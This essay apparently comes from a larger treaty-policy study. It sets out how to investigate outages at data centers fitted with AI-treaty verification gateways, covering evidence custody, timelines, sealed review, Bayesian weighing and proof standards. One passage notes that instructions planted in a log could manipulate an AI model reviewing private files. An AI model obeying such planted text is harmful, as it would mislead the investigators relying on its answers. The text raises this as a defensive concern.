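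After an outage, both sides should freeze their logs. An automatic hold is safer than a request by telephone, which may come too late. The hold should cover the operator's door records, work orders, cooling controls and network commands, as well as the gateway's own log. If entries are numbered in sequence, a deletion will leave a gap.

Before anyone moves the device, technicians should photograph every cable, indicator light and seal. They should then put the device in a container, close it with both sides' seals, record the seal numbers and start the chain of custody. If the verifier has nobody on site, a neutral person living nearby could witness this, and the verifier could watch by video.

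A broken seal or a missing signature does not prove tampering, since someone may have dropped the container or made some other mistake. Unless a camera recorded the storage room, investigators may be unable to tell an accident from a deliberate act. Even an honest mistake could make the device useless as evidence. The same problem arose when Iran examined IAEA cameras after an attack on one of its workshops in 2021.

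### Building one timeline

Investigators should combine the logs into a single timeline before they discuss theories. A loss of data center load in Virginia shows both the value of such a timeline and the limits of recorder data.

On July 10, 2024, a surge protector failed on a high-voltage line. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets rules for the grid, reconstructs what happened next in *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. The line's automatic controls repeatedly tried to reconnect it, which caused six faults in 82 seconds. Recorders timed each voltage dip to the millisecond. The dips lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds, so a device that measured voltage once a second would probably have missed most or all of them.

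During one disturbance, about 1,500 megawatts of data center load left the grid. The investigation found that the data centers had disconnected themselves, and that the utility's equipment, the obvious suspect, had worked properly and had not disconnected any of the load.

The timeline also showed that about 1,260 megawatts dropped off at the third dip, although this dip was no longer than the one before it. Grid recordings did not show why, but NERC learned the reason from the data center owners. Many facilities had controls that counted voltage dips and typically switched to backup power after three within a minute. The third dip came about 16 seconds after the first. The facilities then stayed on backup power for hours because someone had to reconnect them by hand.

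The computers had backup power, so this was a loss of load rather than an outage, but it is still a good model for a dispute over a tap. Investigators learned from the grid's records when the load dropped and from the owners' settings why it dropped. With only one of these sources, they could easily have blamed the wrong equipment. Power Magazine notes that the effects of such an event on the grid do not appear as a problem in a data center's own log. An operator that saves only its alarms might therefore have no useful evidence.

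A larger event in the same area shows why clocks need to be synchronized. On July 22, 2026, about 3,800 megawatts of load moved to backup power after another line fault. A chart from the regional grid operator, PJM, in *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) shows that total load had fallen by 3,779 megawatts by 7:56:45 a.m. The local utility, Dominion, presented a preliminary timeline at the same meeting that lists a second loss of 1,099 megawatts at 7:57:40, nearly a minute after PJM's chart shows almost all of the fall.

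The two companies may have used systems that take readings at different intervals. The mismatch hardly matters for a broad account of the event, but in a dispute over a gateway it could reverse the apparent cause and effect. If the network failed at 7:56:45 and the gateway at 7:57:40, the network failure appears to have caused the gateway failure. A one-minute shift in either clock could make the gateway appear to have failed first and caused the outage.

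Even a perfect timeline does not settle who was at fault. The chair of PJM's operating committee complained that data centers were "disconnecting too early", according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*. An owner could reply that the controls protected its machines as designed.

### Testing rival explanations

Once investigators have a timeline, and before they open the device, they should write down what evidence they would expect to find under each explanation. Otherwise, they will tend to see whatever they find inside as the cause.

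If an ordinary facility fault caused the outage, similar links without a gateway should have failed too. If the gateway design is defective, identical gateways elsewhere may fail under the same conditions. An attack might leave an unapproved command or firmware version, or stop devices at several sites in the same second. If the host staged the outage, the operator may have moved important customers to another facility beforehand, or saved an unscheduled copy of a model in training just before the outage. Each of these signs could have an innocent explanation, so investigators need to look for all of them in every case, including any that would embarrass the side that appointed them.

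Investigators can also check for the same defect in parts that did not fail. After the July 2026 event, Dominion's preliminary finding was that a metal sleeve on the power line had overheated, apparently because someone had tightened the bolts on a connection incorrectly. The company inspected the remaining bolts on the line, found no problems, and X-rayed the sleeves on the other conductors. This suggested an isolated installation error, though a formal analysis was due later. Similarly, if an installer had bent one fiber too sharply, investigators would want to inspect every other fiber that person had handled.

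The next step is to try to reproduce the fault on a reference unit. Running the unit and waiting for the fault to appear will not work for rare faults. Suppose a bug stops each gateway once in a million hours on average. In a data center with 800 gateways, one will stop about every seven weeks, but six reference units running for a month would have less than a 0.5% chance of showing the fault.

Investigators therefore have to recreate the conditions in the timeline, such as the temperature, voltage dip and packet rate. They should start with artificial traffic that copies the size and timing of the original packets but not their contents. If the fault depends on the contents, they can replay the real traffic in a closed room at the data center.

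Reproducing the failure shows that the gateway could have failed in this way, but engineers still need the logs to establish that it did. A failed attempt may mean that the gateway was not at fault or that the engineers missed an important condition. They should report exactly what they tried and for how long, so that nobody presents a short test as proof that the design is safe.

### Opening the device

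Investigators should compare the seals with the custody record, copy the memory and take X-rays, in that order, before they open the device. Both sides should be present for the opening, because it is often impossible to undo. Before any destructive test, such as grinding down a chip, both sides should agree on the method in writing and practice it on a reference unit.

If one side opens the device alone, fresh tool marks or a replaced seal may reveal it. A careful team might leave no trace, so the camera in the storage room matters as much as the seal. Even if both sides watch the device being opened, they could disagree about whether a burn mark shows where a fault began or was caused by a power surge. Comparing the device with another from the same rack, exposed to the same surge, would help settle this.

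Opening the device can reveal a burned component or a loose connector, but it can't rule out sabotage. Cankaya describes a hidden circuit that researchers made by altering traces of other elements in the silicon, without adding any parts. It was nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. If the examination finds nothing, its report should list the methods used and what they could have detected.

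### Who should investigate

The host has the best access to the facility, and the verifier knows the device best, but either might be responsible for the outage. A joint team with equal numbers from each side could deadlock. Aviation is a useful starting point because its investigators often have to work with governments and manufacturers that could face large claims.

Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, the sole objective of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents. Any proceedings to apportion blame or liability must be separate. The country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation. The countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft can each send a representative to examine the wreckage, attend tests and help read the flight recorders. These countries can also comment on the draft report.

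The main benefit of this separation is candor. A technician is more likely to admit unplugging the wrong cable if the investigators are not deciding whether the technician's employer owes $78 million. The separation also allows faster repairs. If a firmware bug stopped one gateway, hundreds of others may have the same bug, and the verifier should be able to fix them without conceding the claim.

Safety investigations are never completely separate from liability claims, because lawyers read accident reports and a finding that a part broke helps someone suing its manufacturer. US law strikes a reasonable compromise by keeping the national accident investigators' conclusions about probable cause out of lawsuits for damages while letting parties use their factual reports. An AI treaty could do the same by giving the claims panel the timeline, test results and custody records, while keeping interviews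 and safety recommendations out of the claim. The panel would then decide for itself what caused the outage.

Governments can still disagree about the cause of an accident when the investigation is barred from assigning blame. After an EgyptAir plane crashed into the Atlantic in 1999, Egypt asked the United States to lead the investigation. The American investigators concluded in 2002 that the relief first officer's control inputs had caused the crash. Egypt's authorities rejected this and argued for a mechanical failure. Both sides had the same wreckage and recordings, but blaming the first officer was much more damaging to Egypt's national airline, while a mechanical failure would have been much more damaging to the American company that built the plane.

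An AI treaty should therefore follow the aviation model, except that the host should not lead the investigation. The chair and most of the team would come from countries with no stake in the outage, and the rest would be engineers from the host, the verifier and the operator. The manufacturer could advise without a vote. The treaty members should agree on a roster of possible chairs in advance, because a government that dislikes the evidence could otherwise spend three weeks objecting to candidates while the evidence deteriorates. No investigator should later sit on the claims panel.

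If the team finds signs of a deliberate act, it should preserve them and inform a separate body. A confidential interview will not make an official who staged an outage confess, and a safety inquiry lacks the powers and the protections for suspects that a criminal investigation needs.

### The Iberian blackout panel

The investigation of the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal followed a similar model, with much larger losses at stake. Two weeks later, ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up an expert panel. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes a panel of 49 members from grid operators, regional coordination centers, national regulators and the European Union's energy regulation agency. The panel's two leaders came from Austrian and Hungarian grid operators that the blackout had not affected. Experts from the affected Spanish, Portuguese and French operators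 also took part.

The panel published a factual report on the sequence of events in October 2025 and a final report on the causes in March 2026. This order also makes sense for a data center outage, because the parties may be able to agree that a gateway stopped at 2:14 a.m. long before they agree on why.

Getting the data was the hardest part of investigating the 2025 Iberian blackout. A month after the blackout, the panel's organizers told the Spanish government in a letter, ENTSO-E's *Data Collection for the investigation of the 28 April 2025 Iberian Blackout* (2025), that companies were reluctant to share their records and cited legal duties of confidentiality. The organizers promised to keep the data strictly confidential and use it only for the investigation. The panel still spent five months collecting data and made about 150 formal requests, and could accurately reconstruct the event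 only in August, according to Lusa's *Portugal* (2025). Some companies still did not consent.

The panel eventually had more than 300 gigabytes of data, according to heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*. But fault records were missing, and the grid had too few synchronized recorders to fully reconstruct the unstable minutes before the blackout, according to Digital Substation.

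The panel could still explain how the system collapsed. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) lists three main losses of generation in southern and western Spain, of 355, 727 and 928 megawatts, which total about 2,000 megawatts in 20 seconds. Plants disconnected because the voltage was too high. Some had been helping to hold it down, so their loss pushed it up further. Emergency systems that disconnected customers could not stop this kind of failure.

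The panel found no single root cause. Many generators had protection settings that broke the rules or did not suit the grid, and some conventional plants did not provide the voltage control expected of them. Renewable plants did not adjust to changes in voltage. The grid operator switched its own voltage control equipment manually, which took time, and only about 58% of one important type was connected just before the collapse. The steps that calmed earlier oscillations had also raised the voltage.

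This explanation is technically good but hard to base a claim on, because almost every company can point to someone else's contribution. The panel said it was not assigning liability and left that to national authorities. Ara's *Iberdrola's legal battle against Redeia over the massive blackout is reignited* reports that the head of the Spanish grid operator's parent company had already blamed a solar plant in Badajoz, and that Iberdrola, which people in the industry identified as the plant's owner, sued over the statements.

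The companies also disputed access to evidence. An Iberdrola representative told Spain's Congreso de los Diputados that the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had given police around 8,000 conversations and more than 1,000 emails during an inquiry into a possible cyberattack. Iberdrola had asked to see them. A data center treaty should specify whether the other parties can see material from a criminal inquiry, because an allegation of sabotage could otherwise keep the best records from them for years.

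In April 2026, less than a month after the panel's final report, Spain's energy regulator, the CNMC, opened proceedings against companies in the sector (CNMC, 2026). It later opened 15 more. According to Diari Catalunya's *CNMC expands blackout investigation with 15 new sanctioning proceedings*, the regulator insisted that it was not attributing the blackout to those companies just by opening proceedings. It has 18 months to decide, and Ara's *The unfinished puzzle of the great blackout* notes that the outcome will matter to insurers and others seeking compensation.

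Three CNMC employees had sat on the expert panel. There is no sign that they misused its data, but a company deciding whether to hand over an unflattering log would notice that its regulator was on the panel. The panel's promise of confidentiality would have been more convincing if no member had worked for a body that could impose fines. For the same reason, nobody from the agency that judges treaty compliance should be among the investigators of a data center outage.

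By December 3, 2026, the regulator had calculated its first penalties, for minor infringements, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026). Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) reported that the regulator expected to close about 50 cases in March 2027 and leave Red Eléctrica's for last. In November, Economía Digital's *Repsol demanda a Iberdrola, Endesa, Naturgy y Red Eléctrica por el apagón* (2026) reported that the oil company Repsol had sued Iberdrola, Endesa and Naturgy for €120 million, with Red Eléctrica as jointly liable.

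Because the inquiry was separate from the claims, it produced an explanation in 11 months, while the disputes over money were still at an early stage after 19 months. An AI treaty can improve on this by making access to evidence a condition of the facility agreement. The operator would list the logs it keeps, agree to release them to investigators, and put matching terms in its contracts with suppliers and customers. Investigators would then not have to negotiate for each file after an outage.

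### Examining evidence that both sides want to keep secret

Even an operator that has agreed to release its logs will not want a rival government to read them, because they may reveal how large a new model is, when its training began and which customers use the data center. The verifier also has secrets, which may include its encryption keys and the methods it uses to detect cheating, even if it shared the device's basic design during mutual vetting.

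Outage investigators usually need to know only when a packet arrived and whether it left, not what it contained. The recorders should therefore store counts and times separately from contents, so that most investigations never require access to the contents.

If the investigators need secret material, they can use a sealed review. They work in a closed room inside the data center, without their own phones or laptops, and only a short agreed report leaves the room. A second room on the verifier's premises could hold the verifier's design files. Before reading a log, the investigators check it against the hashes that both sides received during normal operation. A missing or mismatched log is itself an important finding.

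The reviewers should be experts whom both sides have cleared in advance. Each side could veto a limited number of candidates, since with unlimited vetoes it could reject everyone competent. Because the reviewers need to understand data center networks, many will have worked for a competitor of the operator or a supplier of the verifier. They might agree not to work for either kind of company for two years afterwards if the treaty's members paid them enough. Working in mixed pairs would make it harder for one reviewer to copy secrets or bias a finding unnoticed.

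The report can consist mostly of answers to yes-or-no questions that both sides have approved. For a failed gateway, these might include:

- Did packets stop leaving the gateway while they were still arriving?
- Did its supply voltage leave the agreed range in the preceding ten seconds?
- Was it running the approved firmware?
- Did anyone send it a command in the preceding 24 hours?
- Did comparable links without a gateway fail in the same minute?
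- Was a permitted backup available, and if so, did the operator leave it off?

Nuclear arms control has precedents for this approach. Cankaya describes CIVET, a system that analyzes radiation measurements from a warhead using simple hardware and jointly developed software. It shows inspectors only a go or no-go result. A similar program could answer several of the questions above, because they only require comparing two times or two hashes.

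Harder questions might suit an AI model, which could read millions of log entries quickly. In Agentic Witnessing, a protocol that Cankaya also discusses, a model reads private files and can answer only True, False, Unsure or Error. Each answer carries at most two bits of information, so 50 answers could reveal no more than 100 bits, about as much as a dozen characters of text. But someone could plant instructions in a log to manipulate the model, so human reviewers should check any answer that might decide the case.

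The number of bits in an answer doesn't measure how sensitive it is. The question "Was the facility training a model when it failed?" has a one-bit answer, which might be what a rival wants to know. Each side should be able to object to a question, and the chair should then look for a version that reveals less, such as whether the load on the gateway exceeded its agreed limit.

A badly worded question can also mislead. If reviewers are asked "Did the gateway fail?", the answer may be yes even though a power surge had already destroyed half the rack. Reviewers who can answer "unsure" aren't forced into a yes or no, but they may overuse it to avoid trouble. They should have to explain each "unsure" in a sealed annex that the claims panel's own cleared expert can read.

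A fixed list of questions will miss something, so reviewers need a second round after they see the first answers. Both rounds should have short deadlines, perhaps a week each. If a side refuses to answer a question that the chair considers fair and necessary, the report should record the refusal and the reason given. The claims panel should then decide how much the refusal counts against that side.

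## Deciding the cause when the evidence is incomplete

A claims panel may have to rule on an outage even when a log is missing, the suspect device works normally in the laboratory, or the expert reviewers answered "unsure" to the main question. It can still estimate how likely each explanation is, but only if it knows how often data centers fail without monitoring equipment.

### How often data centers fail anyway

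Half of the 754 data center operators surveyed in 2025 had suffered an impactful outage in the previous three years, down from 74% in 2020. Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk report these figures in *Annual outage analysis 2026*, a study by the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers. Power problems caused 45% of the latest impactful outages, although only 96 operators answered that question.

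A host can reasonably suspect the monitoring equipment, because protective equipment and maintenance work have caused data center outages. The share of outages blamed on fire suppression systems rose by six percentage points in a year, and Donnellan and colleagues think accidental activation may be part of the reason. In late 2025, a mistake during cooling system maintenance caused an 11-hour outage that disrupted financial trading worldwide. In South Korea, a battery caught fire while workers were removing it, and hundreds of government systems went down.

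Donnellan and colleagues caution that nobody yet understands failures at AI data centers well. The best available figures come from companies that train large models, a process in which one broken part usually stops thousands of chips. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that Meta's 2024 training run for Llama 3, on 16,384 GPUs, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, and that hardware caused 78% of them.

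Clusters have since grown, and interruptions have become more frequent. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) estimate that Meta would have a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs, or 80 a day. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs might therefore have about 160 a day, roughly 125 of them hardware failures. That is somewhat more than the 96 a day that Cankaya and colleagues estimated.

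With the usual training method, each failure in a 100,000-GPU job stops the whole job for up to ten minutes. If a treaty counted every such stop as an outage, the host could file 80 complaints a day. A drafter should therefore set a minimum length for an outage, perhaps an hour, and let investigators look at shorter stops only if they recur on the same monitored links.

Frequent failures also make coincidences common. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between chips, cites an estimate that even if each network link lasted five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first failure in under half an hour. Suppose technicians service the taps on 1,000 such links in one two-hour visit each month. Even if they never make a mistake, the chance that at least one of those links fails during a given visit is about 4.5%, and the chance that this happens at least once in a year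 is 42%.

A failure elsewhere in the building is almost certain during a two-hour visit. At a rate of one every 18 minutes, six or seven would occur.

### Failures that leave little evidence

Salpekar and colleagues break down 678 interruptions of a training job on about 32,000 GPUs and list only 1% as unknown. That figure makes diagnosis look easier than it is, because another 9% were communication timeouts and 5.6% were system reboots, labels that describe what happened but not why. The published breakdown therefore gives no underlying cause for nearly 16% of the interruptions.

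The same symptom can also have different causes. In *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined 26 cases in which a large training job hung. Infrastructure problems caused 21, and the engineers' own code caused five. They write that when a job fails just after engineers change its code, it is difficult to tell whether the new code or the infrastructure is at fault. An outage just after a gateway's firmware update would be difficult to attribute for the same reason.

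A failure often leaves no broken part to find. *Leto* (2026), which proposes a faster way to restart jobs, reports that restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large ByteDance jobs and 73% in a separate study of 256 GPUs. An investigator who opens a tap a week after such a failure may find nothing wrong with it or with anything else.

Operators have little reason to find the exact cause. ByteDance's system removes a whole group of suspect machines rather than leave thousands of GPUs idle while engineers look for the faulty one. This makes sense when training a model, but a claims panel would learn only that the fault was probably somewhere in the group.

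Diagnostic software may be least reliable where a tap would sit, between the sending and receiving servers. Salpekar and colleagues deliberately caused about 1,500 failures, and their tool identified the right server 97.8% of the time. Its rare mistakes typically came when it could not distinguish a fault in the sender from one in the receiver. If a tap between them failed, a tool designed to find bad servers might well identify one of the two servers as the cause.

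Corrupted data is even harder to trace, because a chip can produce wrong numbers without any error message. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports Google's estimate that this happened every week or two while it trained Gemini. Engineers at Meta traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers, and some investigations took days. A gateway that rewrites packet headers would easily be blamed for corrupted data, so the host's record of earlier failures should include these errors.

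### Comparing outages before and after installation

A host's simplest argument is that outages became more common after the equipment arrived. Suppose a data center had six outages in the 24 months before installation and five in the 12 months after it. The rate rose from three a year to five, so the host's minister could truthfully say that the outage rate had risen by two thirds.

To test this, assume that the equipment made no difference. Each of the 11 outages then had a one-in-three chance of falling in the last 12 of the 36 months. The probability that exactly *k* of them did so is

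C(11, *k*) × (1/3)ᵏ × (2/3)¹¹⁻ᵏ,

where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* outages from 11. Adding up the results for *k* = 0 to 4 gives 71%. The remaining 29% is the chance that five or more fell in the last year. An increase at least this large would therefore happen in more than a quarter of data centers whose equipment was harmless.

With six outages before installation, the host would need nine in the following year to bring this chance below 5%. Eight would leave it at 5.8%.

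However, the verifier can't use this result to show that its equipment is safe. If the equipment had raised the rate from three outages a year to five, there would be only about a 7% chance of nine or more in the first year. The test would usually miss a real increase of two outages a year.

The split of six and five is most likely if the equipment raised the rate by two thirds. Even then, it is only 1.4 times as likely as it would be if the equipment had no effect, so a panel should give the split only a little weight.

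Most facilities would provide even less data, since half of operators report no impactful outage in three years. The comparison can also mislead if something else changed at the same time, such as the host doubling its number of servers or starting to record small outages it used to ignore. Pooling data from many monitored facilities would help a lot, especially if some received their equipment later than others.

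### Weighing the evidence about one outage

A panel usually has to decide what caused a particular outage. It can do this by starting with the odds that the device was to blame and adjusting them for each piece of evidence:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the device is the cause ÷ chance of the evidence otherwise).

Suppose the starting odds are 1 to 40, meaning that a device causes one outage of this type for every 40 with other causes. The outage began within a day after technicians serviced the device. They visit 12 times a year, so an unrelated outage would have a 12/365 chance, or about 3.3%, of starting within a day after a visit. If the device was the cause, the chance is much higher, because technicians move cables and load firmware during a visit. Assume it is 50%.

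The visit therefore multiplies the odds by 0.5 ÷ (12/365), or about 15.2. The new odds are 15.2/40 = 0.38, a probability of 0.38/1.38, or about 28%. The device is still probably not the cause, despite the suspicious timing.

Investigators then find a log showing that the tapped link failed before anything else. If that order of failure is ten times as likely when the device caused the outage as when it did not, the odds that the device was to blame rise from 0.38 to 3.8, which is a probability of about 79%.

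These results depend heavily on the starting odds:

| Starting odds that the device is the cause | Probability after the service visit | Probability after the visit and the log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 60% | 94% |
| 1 to 40 | 28% | 79% |
| 1 to 100 | 13% | 60% |
| 1 to 400 | 4% | 28% |

A host that starts with odds of 1 to 10 that the monitoring equipment caused the outage, and a verifier that starts with odds of 1 to 400, could agree on every fact and still reach probabilities of 94% and 28%. They should therefore set the starting odds in the facility agreement, before either knows which number would help it.

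Meta's figures can serve as a rough basis for the starting odds. Network switches and cables caused 36 of its 678 training interruptions. If monitoring devices caused half as many, they would add 18, and the odds that a monitoring device caused a given interruption would be 18 to 678, or about 1 to 38. This is only a starting guess, because a training interruption is not the same as a data center outage. The treaty's members should replace it as they gain experience with the equipment.

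The timing of a technician's visit is informative only if the visit was to the gateway on the failed link. In a data center with 800 gateways that each get a monthly visit, technicians make about 26 visits a day, so every outage will follow a visit to some gateway. The panel also has to fix the time window in advance, because a host that counts any outage within three days of a visit, instead of one, roughly triples its chances of finding a coincidence.

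Multiplying the two factors also assumes that the visit and the log are independent pieces of evidence. If technicians briefly unplugged the tapped link as part of their normal work, the log would show that link going down first, whatever caused the outage. The log might then be only three times as likely if the device caused the outage as if it didn't, which would lower the final probability from 79% to 53%.

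Panels should not treat the 79% figure as a measurement. The calculation is useful mainly because it requires each side to state its assumptions, which the other side can then challenge.

### Who has to prove the cause

Legal rules determine what a panel does with a probability like 79%. The *standard of proof* is how convincing the evidence must be, and the *burden of proof* determines which side loses if the evidence is too weak.

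A state that seeks compensation normally bears the burden of proving causation. In *Armed Activities* (2022), which concerned damage that Uganda caused in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that the claimant must generally prove "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury. Even under strict liability, a host would therefore have to prove that the tap caused the outage.

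The ICJ reversed the burden of proof for Ituri, a Congolese district that Uganda had occupied. Uganda had a duty to prevent abuses by others there, so it had to show that its failure to prevent them had not caused a particular injury. A host might argue that a verifier has similar control over a sealed gateway. The analogy seems weak, because the host controls everything around the gateway, and the court kept the ordinary rule outside Ituri. A drafter who wants the verifier to disprove causation should write that into the treaty.

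The standard of proof is less settled. The lowest of the usual standards for a final decision is the *preponderance of evidence*, which requires one side's evidence to outweigh the other's. *Clear and convincing evidence* is more demanding, and proof *beyond reasonable doubt* is more demanding still, as Opinio Juris' *The Quest for Standard of Proof Required for Invoking Climate Change Obligations* (2025) explains.

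The ICJ has asked for "conclusive" or "fully conclusive" evidence of grave wrongdoing and for "sufficient" or "convincing" evidence in other cases. *The Standard of Proof at the ICJ* (Bills, 2025) found that the court applies these terms inconsistently and rarely explains its choice. *Towards a Predictable Standard of Proof in International Adjudication* (Zavala Achurra and Salas Kantor) says that whether a claim is proved often depends on whose evidence the tribunal finds more persuasive.

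An AI treaty should choose a standard of proof explicitly because the choice could easily decide the case. If the host has to show only that the tap was more likely than not the cause, it wins at 79% and loses at 28%. Courts rarely attach percentages to the higher standards, but if the panel took clear and convincing evidence to mean at least 75%, the host would barely win at starting odds of 1 to 40 and lose at 1 to 100.

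"More likely than not" seems the right standard of proof for an ordinary compensation claim. A wrong decision in either direction costs someone the same amount, so there is no strong reason to favor the verifier. A higher standard would leave many operators uncompensated for outages that the equipment probably caused.

### What the Corfu Channel case adds

In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, in a channel that the British navy had swept and considered safe. Three weeks later, British minesweepers found 22 mines there. Britain blamed Albania, but most of the evidence about who had laid the mines was in places that Britain could not search, so the ICJ (1949) had to decide how much it could infer without it.

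The court held that Albania's control of its waters did not shift the burden of proof and did not by itself show that Albania knew about the mines. But because such control often prevents the victim from getting direct proof, the court said the victim should have "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". Such evidence has special weight when several connected facts lead to a single conclusion. The court allowed this indirect proof but still required the inferences to leave no room for reasonable doubt.

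Some of the inferences came from Albania's conduct. It had watched the channel closely and had even fired toward British ships. After the minesweeping, it complained about the British navy but did not protest against whoever had mined its waters or open an inquiry.

The court also sent naval experts to the coast. They estimated that laying the mines would have taken two to two and a half hours, and the nearest mine was only 500 meters from shore. When they sent out a small, blacked-out motor ship on a moonless night, observers on the coast saw and heard it. The experts concluded that lookouts keeping a normal watch must have noticed the minelaying.

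The court found by 11 votes to 5 that Albania was responsible, because Albania had known about the mines and had not warned the ships, although it had almost two hours to do so after its lookouts reported the ships. Judge Zoričić disagreed, partly because nobody knew when the mines were laid or what the weather was that night. This is a fair criticism, since the inference that Albania knew about the mines depended on the lookouts being at their posts in normal conditions.

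The court never established who had laid the mines. Britain had alleged that two Yugoslav ships laid them with Albania's help, but its main witness had only seen mines being loaded onto the ships in a Yugoslav port. The judges said such a grave charge required more certainty.

### Applying the rule to the host and the verifier

In a data center dispute, unlike in Corfu Channel, each side controls part of the evidence. The host controls the site, and the verifier controls the device's design files, its test results and the keys that approve firmware updates. Each side should therefore be allowed to rely on inferences where the other controls the evidence.

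Suppose the verifier suspects that the host staged the outage. The operator's door records for the hour before it are missing, the operator had moved its largest customer to another site that afternoon, and the host opened no internal inquiry. None of these facts proves much alone, but together they resemble the evidence against Albania.

The host could use the same reasoning if it suspected a bad firmware update. If the verifier refused to release its update log and a day later replaced the firmware on every other gateway without explanation, the panel could infer that the verifier had found a bug.

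The more exclusively one side controlled the missing evidence, the stronger the inference that can be drawn against it. Both sides should keep copies of the gateway's log, and a side that has its own copy has little reason to ask for leniency on proof because the other's is missing.

A party's refusal to produce evidence should also count against it only to the extent that an innocent party would be less likely to refuse than one at fault. Suppose a verifier with a defective device would withhold its design files 60% of the time, and a verifier with a sound device would do so 30% of the time to protect its secrets. The refusal then doubles the odds that the device was to blame. In the earlier example, it would raise the probability that the device was to blame after the service visit from 28% to 43%, which is still not enough for the host to win.

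A treaty has to clearly authorize adverse inferences from a refusal to produce evidence, because Corfu Channel is a poor precedent for them. The court asked Britain for certain naval orders, and Britain refused, citing secrecy. The judges declined to draw any conclusion from the refusal that differed from those supported by the actual events, so refusing did not hurt Britain's case.

The case is also a warning against seizing evidence. Britain swept the mines without Albania's consent, arguing that the evidence might otherwise disappear. The court unanimously found that this violated Albania's sovereignty, although it accepted Albania's failures after the explosions as a mitigating circumstance. A verifier that secretly sent agents to recover its tap would have an even weaker excuse if the treaty already gave it a right to a joint examination.

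The most useful lesson may be that a panel can assign responsibility without identifying the attacker. Suppose a hacker stopped a data center through a security hole in a gateway, and the verifier had known about the hole for a month without warning the host. The verifier's position would resemble Albania's. Under the illustrative clause, a shared fund pays for attacks by outsiders, but a drafter could make the verifier pay instead if it had concealed the hole.

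### Why sabotage needs more proof than a defect

Evidence that a device caused an outage is often no evidence that anyone intended it. If a link failed first, soon after a service visit, the cause could be a loose connector, a firmware bug or a hidden shutdown command. In the earlier example, the probability that the device was the cause reached 79%. If one in 50 device-caused outages were sabotage by the verifier, the probability of sabotage would be only about 1.6%.

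To change this, the host needs evidence that would be unlikely without sabotage. Suppose investigators find an unapproved shutdown command with the verifier's digital signature, and that this finding is 200 times as likely if the verifier sabotaged the data center as if it did not. The probability that the verifier did it rises to about 76%. Serious doubt remains, because a third state might have stolen the signing key or the host might have planted the record.

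Wrongly finding sabotage also does much more harm than wrongly blaming a defect. It removes the cap on liability, and the host may leave the treaty or retaliate against the verifier's own data centers. When a panel wrongly blames a defect, the verifier loses some money and retests a sound device.

The ICJ has often been cautious with such charges. In the Bosnian genocide case, the applicant asked for a balance of probabilities, but the court required evidence that was "fully conclusive", according to the *Cambridge International Law Journal* (CILJ). In the Oil Platforms case, the ICJ (2003) found that the evidence did not conclusively show that Iran had laid the mine that damaged an American warship. The United States had relied partly on that incident to justify attacking Iranian oil platforms, and the court rejected the justification.

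Sabotage of a data center is much less grave than genocide, so requiring "fully conclusive" evidence may be too strict. Clear and convincing evidence would be a reasonable minimum, and the treaty's drafters might also require the panel to be unanimous. The same standard should apply if the verifier accuses the host of staging the outage, since that charge is just as serious.

This caution should rarely leave an honest operator unpaid. The host can recover up to the cap without proving intent, and more than the cap if the verifier skipped a required test. If the panel thinks there is a 60% chance that the host staged the outage, the host's claim fails because the equipment was probably not the cause, and the panel doesn't have to accuse the host of lying.

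### Plausible deniability

A high standard of proof helps a careful saboteur. Cankaya points out that a technical mismatch "does not come with a label" showing whether the cause was deliberate cheating, a random hardware error or a software mistake. A state that expects others to accept malfunction as an excuse has less reason to fear detection. But if the verifier treats every bug as a deliberate violation, false alarms will quickly destroy the agreement.

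Cankaya is mainly concerned with hosts that hide forbidden AI work, but the argument also applies to outages. A verifier could disable a rival's data center and call it a bug, or a host could stop its own data center and blame a bug in the verifier's tap. Real bugs are common, so either explanation is believable whether the party giving it is innocent or guilty.

Cankaya proposes testing the system to learn what its typical false positives look like. This is worthwhile because engineers who know that a gateway crashes in three particular ways should be more suspicious if it crashes in a fourth.

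Cankaya's demand that every investigation find either error or malice is less convincing. If the memory was erased and the logs fit both a bug and an attack, a panel that must choose will guess, and a government that loses because of a guess will not trust the next panel. The treaty should allow the panel to report that it could not determine the cause.

### Possible verdicts

The panel could choose from six verdicts, with these results under the illustrative clause:

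| Verdict | Suggested standard | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Defect or servicing error | More likely than not | The verifier repays its share, up to the cap |
| Fault in the facility | More likely than not | The verifier repays nothing |
| Several causes | More likely than not for each | The verifier repays only for the part its equipment caused |
| Attack by an outsider through the equipment | More likely than not | The shared fund pays, even if nobody can name the attacker |
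| Deliberate act by the host or verifier | Clear and convincing | The verifier owes nothing if the host did it, and loses the cap if it did it itself |
| Undetermined | No other verdict meets its standard | The default rules apply |

The panel will probably often find several causes, since Donnellan and colleagues write that outages rarely have a single one. It should then divide the loss according to what each cause did, as with the ten-minute tap fault and the unused backup link described earlier, rather than choose a convenient percentage. In *Armed Activities*, Congo asked Uganda to pay for 45% of certain damage because Uganda had influence over about that share of the territory. The ICJ found no legal or factual basis for this figure, but added that the existence of several causes did not free Uganda from paying altogether.

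The panel should vote on whether the tap caused the outage before it votes on intent. Suppose one member believes that the tap was defective, another that the verifier sabotaged it, and the third that a router failed. If they vote on complete explanations, each gets one vote and the verdict is undetermined. Voting on causation first would produce a two-to-one finding that the tap caused the outage, so the host could at least recover the capped amount.

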